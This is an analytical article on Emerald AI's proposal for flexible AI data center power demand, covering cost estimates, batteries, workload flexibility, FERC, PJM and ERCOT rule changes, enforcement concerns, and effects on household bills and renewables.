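The next step is a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, built with Nvidia and the data center owner Digital Realty. Sivaram said in June that it would open later in 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that it has opened. Its size matters because some problems only appear at scale. Mughees and colleagues report that more than 3 GW of data centers in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid in July 2026 after a power line fault, pushing up the voltage across the region. A sudden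 drop in demand can be as dangerous as a sudden rise, so large data centers will have to coordinate their cuts in ways that a 130 kW cluster can't test.

### What flexing costs

In his World Economic Forum article, Sivaram estimated the annual costs of a 1 GW AI campus at $5 billion for GPUs, $2.6 billion for the building and network, and about $590 million for electricity. If the campus gives up half a percent of its output, and that output is worth its share of the hardware and building costs, the campus loses about $38 million a year and saves about $3 million on electricity.

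The real loss could be much higher. SemiAnalysis estimates revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt, and half a percent of that is $500 million. But the loss could also be lower than $38 million, since operators would slow their least valuable jobs first and slowing a chip cuts its output by a smaller percentage than its power use.

An earlier connection reverses the result. A data center that runs at 99.5 percent for a year instead of waiting for a connection gains 199 times as much output as it gives up, whatever that output is worth. Sivaram told Latitude Media that his 200 MW site could create "billions of dollars of value" by getting its extra 30 MW a year early. The extra capacity is worth only about $230 million a year based on his own cost figures, but $3 billion based on SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate.

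Private gas plants, which cost about $5 billion per gigawatt, are another alternative to flexing. Flexing is far cheaper if it costs $38 million a year. If it costs $500 million a year, ten years of flexing would cost as much as the plant, though the plant also needs fuel.

### Why not just use batteries?

A battery could let a data center make the same cuts without slowing any work. Roberts raised this with Sivaram, pointing out that most cuts would be short. The Duke results support Roberts's point, since the average cut at the 0.5 percent level lasts about two hours.

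Sivaram answered that utilities may also need data centers to cut demand for long periods, and that a battery big enough to cover them is too expensive. A 100 MW data center that cuts its grid demand by 25 MW needs 50 MWh of storage for a two-hour event, but 600 MWh for a 24-hour one. Pausing jobs needs no extra equipment however long the event lasts, although more work is lost in longer events.

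Batteries also have to recharge. Shayle Kann, the host of the Latitude Media interviews, pointed out that a 200 MW data center with a 200 MW connection has no spare power for this when running at full capacity. (Kann's firm led a $25 million investment in Emerald.) The constraint is probably modest, since Sivaram says that even a busy data center may use only 75 percent of its capacity.

By Sivaram's figures, a battery is better than reducing computing for short cuts in grid demand. A 1 GW campus would need about 500 MWh of storage to cut its demand by a quarter for two hours. If that saved $38 million of computing a year, the battery would be worth $76 per kilowatt-hour annually, or $760 over ten years, which is probably well above what a large battery costs. It wouldn't cover the deepest or longest cuts, but it would cover many of the others.

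Sivaram's best argument is that some computing is more valuable than the rest, which this calculation leaves out. He and Kann compare the choice between slowing jobs and using the battery to how grid operators run power plants, starting with the cheapest and adding more expensive ones as demand rises. A data center could rank its options the same way. Some jobs, such as adapting a model to a company's documents overnight, can be delayed with almost no loss, so they should slow down before the battery discharges. The battery should come next, and urgent jobs should slow down last. The order would change from hour to hour with the battery's charge and the mix of work. Sivaram therefore recommends a smaller battery combined with software, which seems sensible for any data center with enough work that can wait.

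### How much work can wait?

The largest training runs are poorly suited to flexible operation because thousands of GPUs work in step and exchange results constantly, so slowing some of them holds up the rest. Sivaram told Volts that these runs are probably the least suitable for his software, and that Emerald would rather not work on them yet. Mughees and colleagues likewise find that large-scale training resembles a steady industrial load from hour to hour. They cite a Meta model trained on 16,000 GPUs, whereas the biggest training job in Phoenix used 64.

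According to Mughees and colleagues, operators also generally can't defer or interrupt individual urgent inference requests without breaking their promises to users. In the Phoenix test, the software did not adjust real-time inference. Operators can move such work to another data center, but only if that one has spare capacity.

Roberts asked whether flexibility will shrink as more computing goes to inference. Sivaram said that the split between training and inference is too crude, because a lot of inference isn't urgent. An AI agent doing research in the background can wait, and Google now sells slower and faster versions of its inference service at different prices. Google's pricing is better evidence of flexibility than a test in which the experimenters chose the tags, because paying customers decide for themselves what can wait.

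Estimates of how flexible AI workloads are vary widely. Sivaram says the chief AI scientist at Databricks, a software company that helped design the Phoenix test, expected only 10 percent of the work on a typical Databricks cluster to be impossible to pause or delay. In the four job mixes used in Phoenix, the share the software had to leave alone ranged from zero to 44 percent. Sivaram also cites a March 2026 paper, co-written by Emerald's chief scientist, which found that AI workloads could cut their power by 18 to 55 percent. Even a 55 percent cut is not enough for the worst hours in the Duke study, so a new data center would still need a battery, a generator or another site to take its work.

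## What does he want governments to change, and how much has been adopted?

Sivaram mainly wants data centers to get faster and larger grid connections if they commit to cutting demand when the grid is strained. In March 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that Emerald calls this a "flexible-load fast track".

He wants governments to encourage flexibility with incentives rather than require it. On Volts, Roberts asked whether it might one day be mandatory for every data center. Sivaram replied that many older sites run a mix of ordinary cloud computing that is probably poorly suited to flexibility, and that he favored "the carrot approach, not the stick approach". Developers who want uninterrupted power could still apply in the usual way, but "it just might take forever".

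In practice, AI companies may have little choice. Sivaram predicted in the same interview that by 2030 nobody will be able to add a gigawatt of data center demand to the American grid unless that demand is flexible. If the usual route takes a decade, companies racing each other will have to take the fast route.

He has been less clear about how flexible a data center should have to be to qualify. A workable rule has to specify how much a data center must cut its demand, how quickly, for how long and for how many hours a year. A lenient rule would attract more developers, but a new site that could cut its demand by only 25 percent would still overload the grid in the worst hours examined in the Duke study.

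### The AI Energy Management Alliance

Emerald, Google and Nvidia launched the AI Energy Management Alliance on September 16, 2026, to lobby for these changes in Washington and the states. Sivaram wrote that it had 18 member companies, but *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists 18 launch partners in addition to the three founders, for a total of 21.

Most of the alliance's partners would profit from faster grid connections. Anthropic needs power to train and run its models, and Nvidia sells more chips when more data centers open. AES, RWE, Constellation and NRG sell electricity, Fluence sells large batteries, and Voltus organizes demand response. The partners also include the utility National Grid and ClearPath, a conservative clean energy group. Stan's list has no consumer group and no American regional grid operator, although Parker describes the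 alliance as bringing such operators together.

The alliance wants regulators to judge a data center by how quickly and predictably it can cut its demand, and for how long, regardless of the equipment it uses. This neutrality suits the alliance's members, who sell competing equipment, but it is also sensible policy because a battery can relieve a strained grid as well as a paused training job can.

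Parker says the alliance also wants each site's obligations settled before it connects, including how it must behave during brief grid disturbances. Such rules could help prevent a repeat of the mass disconnection in northern Virginia in July 2026. Under the alliance's principles, connection costs would also reflect a site's actual effect on the grid, so a flexible data center would pay less if it made an upgrade unnecessary.

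### Which rules have changed?

No single American regulator can grant Sivaram's request. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states oversee retail sales. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's control.

On June 18, 2026, FERC gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their existing tariffs (their official prices and terms of service) or propose changes. According to FERC's summary, new transmission services for flexible users were one of five subjects the operators had to address. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in its guide, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. Sivaram overstated what FERC did when he wrote in September that it had told the operators to accommodate big users that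 accept limits on their power in exchange for connecting sooner.

The orders still put pressure on the operators. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, found that PJM's tariff appeared to be unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. It proposed to define a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, and a flexible one as a large user "willing and able" to limit its withdrawals from the grid under certain conditions. One commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

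The closest match to Sivaram's request is a service that FERC had approved earlier that month for the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. It lets data centers and other large users connect quickly if they accept cuts to their power when the grid is strained, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*.

PJM wanted to curtail large users that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October. The commission said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

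FERC extended the deadline for answering its June orders to mid-November, and five grid operators then proposed tariff changes (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexibility, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

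The one-year review covers only the study and not the construction, so it can't be compared directly with the seven-year wait. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would slow connections for both power plants and customers. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members would have to use the new process. As of early December, the November filings were still proposals.

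Texas may go further than any of these. Sivaram told Volts that under the state's planned rules a flexible data center would become a "controllable load resource", which the grid operator, ERCOT, could direct much as it directs a power plant. The data center would set the highest price it would pay for power. If the price of electricity reached that level, ERCOT would order the data center to cut its demand, and it would have to comply as a condition of its connection.

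Sivaram's example was a price of $2,000 per MWh. By his figures, the chips, building and network of a 1 GW campus cost about $870 per MWh of electricity used, so a typical operator might accept $2,000. But SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate of $100 billion a year equals about $11,400 per MWh. A company earning that much would name a far higher price, or offer to cut only its least valuable work.

Sivaram wrote in September that ERCOT was still "finalizing" these rules. Latitude Media reported that Arushi Sharma Frank, one of Emerald's advisers, had filed a proposal for such a category with ERCOT, so Sivaram's praise for the Texas approach is partly praise for his own side's work.

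He also says that Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, California, has launched the country's first flexible-load interconnection program. A city utility can change its rules faster than a regional grid operator, but it serves a much smaller area. Silicon Valley Power's program and the Southwest Power Pool's service are the two clearest cases of a regulator or utility adopting what Sivaram wants.

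### Can a grid operator rely on the promise?

The most serious objection comes from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which called flexible data center demand a "regulatory fiction" in a report published on November 13, 2025.

The monitor objects partly because PJM's powers are limited. Flexibility in PJM means voluntary demand response, which operators use only in emergencies. As Latitude Media explains, PJM can ask users to reduce demand, but it can't physically shut off a customer's power or send real-time instructions to one large user at its exact location. If data centers don't cut demand as promised, PJM has to buy more backup capacity, which raises everyone's bills.

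The report estimated that if 20 GW of data centers were added to PJM and all of them took part in demand response, other customers would pay an extra $396 million a year. If 10 percent of the new demand opted out, the extra cost would be $5.48 billion, a figure that Bloomberg Government's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025) also gives.

Just 2 GW of inflexible demand can cost so much because PJM buys capacity through auctions, in which power plants offer to be available and a shortage raises the price paid to every plant, not just the last few needed. The estimate assumes that those 2 GW would cause such a shortage. It therefore supports both Sivaram's view that flexibility is valuable and the monitor's view that unreliable flexibility is dangerous.

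Twelve days later the monitor filed a complaint with FERC. In *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025), Monitoring Analytics wrote that PJM lacked "the authority or the capability to order or enforce curtailments". It asked FERC to rule that PJM could make data centers wait until the grid had enough generation and transmission to serve them reliably. The monitor preferred the remedy it had set out a month earlier in *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025), which was to require large data centers to bring their own new generation.

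Sivaram accepts much of this criticism. When Roberts raised it on Volts, Sivaram agreed that demand response had often performed poorly and said that a promise of flexibility must be "legally enforceable and technically enforceable". If a data center failed to cut its demand, it might pay a penalty or lose its connection after two or three failures, or the utility might open its circuit breaker.

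Frank had made a more detailed proposal in CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, which discloses that she advises Emerald. A contract would oblige the data center to follow a set plan for cutting its power use during peaks and emergencies, and meters would send the grid operator live data to confirm that it did. In return, planners would count the promised cuts when deciding whether the site needed new lines or substations. In her newsletter, Luminary Strategies, Frank agreed with the monitor that adding huge constant demand without new capacity makes the grid less reliable and more expensive.

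Penalties will work only if they exceed what a data center earns by breaking its promise to cut power use. If a 100 MW site must cut 25 MW for two hours, it gives up 50 MWh, which could be worth about $570,000 on SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate. The site could treat a $100,000 fine as an operating cost. Losing its grid connection would be a far stronger threat.

Opening a breaker is the surest way to enforce a cut in power use at one site, but it is a poor way to control many sites at once because demand could drop suddenly. A better contract would require gradual, automatic cuts and allow disconnection only as a last resort.

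These contracts resolve the monitor's objection where the grid operator can send direct orders and verify the response, as ERCOT could under the Texas plan, but they don't yet resolve it in PJM. FERC's October decision suggests that a grid operator may lack the legal power to impose cuts even if it is willing to. Cuts that a data center accepts voluntarily in exchange for an earlier connection would have a stronger legal basis, but PJM would still need the equipment to direct them. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reported in June that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines.

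### Would household bills fall?

Sivaram says flexible data centers can lower other people's electricity bills. The claim is politically attractive because, according to Stan, 84 percent of Americans worry that data centers will raise their bills.

Much of a power bill pays for lines, substations and other equipment whose cost hardly changes with use. If a data center buys electricity without requiring more equipment, it helps pay those fixed costs and everyone else's share falls. Sivaram cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, that each 10 percent gain in grid utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent.

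The estimate is plausible. If customers buy 10 percent more electricity and fixed costs stay the same, the fixed cost per unit falls by about 9 percent. For the rate to fall by 3.4 percent, fixed costs must make up about 37 percent of the rate. But Sivaram doesn't explain what "10 percent" means. If it means raising utilization from 50 to 60 percent, customers would have to buy 20 percent more electricity to get the same saving.

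The full 100 GW of flexible data centers, running almost nonstop, would raise the country's electricity use by about a fifth. By Brattle's rule, that would lower rates by 3.4 to roughly 7 percent, depending on which meaning of the rule is right. A household paying $150 a month would save about $5 to $10 a month.

Even that saving depends on data centers avoiding new peaks, including on local lines, and paying a full share of the fixed costs. They may not pay that share, because some grids charge large users for transmission according to their demand at the peak, and a data center that cuts its demand at the right moment could avoid much of the charge. The alliance's proposal to reduce connection costs for flexible sites could also let them pay too little if regulators set the discount too high.

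The price of electricity itself must not rise much either. A data center that cuts its demand at peaks still buys power the rest of the year, when its demand may require more expensive plants to run. Sivaram acknowledged on Volts that bills may go up anyway because of other costs, such as protecting power lines from wildfires. He claims they would still be lower than without the flexible data center.

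He also said that even an ordinary data center, if busy enough, "probably" helps keep bills down. Evidence from PJM suggests otherwise. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest capacity auction, or 38 percent. He put their share of charges from the last four main auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent.

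Those charges result from demand growing faster than supply. Flexible data centers could reduce them, but only if PJM trusted the promised cuts in power use enough to buy less capacity, so savings on bills depend on solving the enforcement problem first.

Sivaram told Volts that flexibility is the "only way" to guarantee that data centers don't raise rates. The monitor's proposal offers another way. A data center could also protect other customers by paying for its own new power plant and any grid upgrades it needs, though building the plant would take longer and cost more than adjusting the data center's computing.

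### Permits, power lines and new technology

Sivaram's priorities have shifted since he founded Emerald. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in late 2024, he gave priority to new transmission lines, easier permitting and a broad, mostly clean mix of power plants, although flexibility already excited him most. Since 2025 he has presented flexibility as the immediate step, which allows time to build transmission and nuclear power.

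He still supports construction. "We need to build as much as humanly possible," he told Volts, but he added that the country still won't be able to build fast enough if AI comes to use half its electricity. Flexible connections also make permitting less urgent, because a site that needs no new line doesn't have to wait for a permit to build one.

But he has said little about how to make permitting easier, which leaves out the hardest choices. Congress could change the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them, by shortening those studies or limiting the time for lawsuits against them. That would anger many environmental groups. Another option is to give FERC more power to approve interstate lines over the objections of states, which now control most decisions about routes, but that would anger many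 state governments.

None of the new connection rules settles this. FERC said its June orders left states' authority to choose, site and permit power plants untouched.

In his 2025 essay on "climate realism" for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sivaram backed next-generation geothermal power, advanced nuclear reactors and solid-state batteries as fields in which America can compete with China. Next-generation geothermal uses drilling methods from the oil and gas industry to reach underground heat in places without natural hot springs. Advanced reactors use new designs, many of them smaller than existing plants. Solid-state batteries replace the liquid inside today's batteries with a solid, which could let them store more energy in the same space.

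Backing new technologies makes sense as industrial policy, because China already makes most of the world's solar panels and lithium batteries at prices American factories struggle to match. It is less useful as a plan for powering AI soon. Geothermal and nuclear plants can supply clean firm power, but they are unlikely to provide much of the 25 GW that Sivaram says developers will lack by 2028. Solid-state batteries generate no power, and ordinary batteries already work well at data centers, where saving space matters less than in a car. For the next few years, cheap solar panels and lithium batteries may help American data centers more than the new technologies in which America hopes to lead.

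### Renewables or gas?

Sivaram told Volts that he started Emerald to help renewable energy. Wind and solar farms produce power when the weather allows, so they benefit from customers who can use more at those times and less at others. Roberts said the Duke study found that making 20 percent of demand flexible would avoid about a fifth of new gas construction, and making 50 percent flexible would avoid about half.

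The flexibility that gets a data center connected would do less than this suggests. A site that cuts its yearly energy use by half a percent can help the grid avoid building gas plants that run only at peaks. On most nights, though, it still draws full power, and existing gas plants may have to burn more fuel to supply it. To match solar and wind output closely, data centers would have to adjust their demand far more often. Sivaram expects them to do so eventually, but today their owners care much more about keeping expensive chips busy.

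A better argument for his view is that a grid connection can replace a private gas plant. Most of the capacity American power developers planned to add in 2026 was solar and batteries, while data centers that generate their own power rely mostly on gas. If faster connections lead data centers to join the grid instead, a growing share of their electricity will come from renewables.

Roberts pointed out that the industry is so far moving toward gas. When he asked when AI would start to benefit renewables, Sivaram answered, "As soon as we demonstrate demand flexibility and get it scaled up". Sivaram also dismissed a recent paper in *Nature* that found data centers would be bad for the climate overall, saying it had not assumed that they would become flexible. But by his own account, the paper's main concern was that AI would help companies extract more oil and gas, which flexible data centers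 would not prevent.
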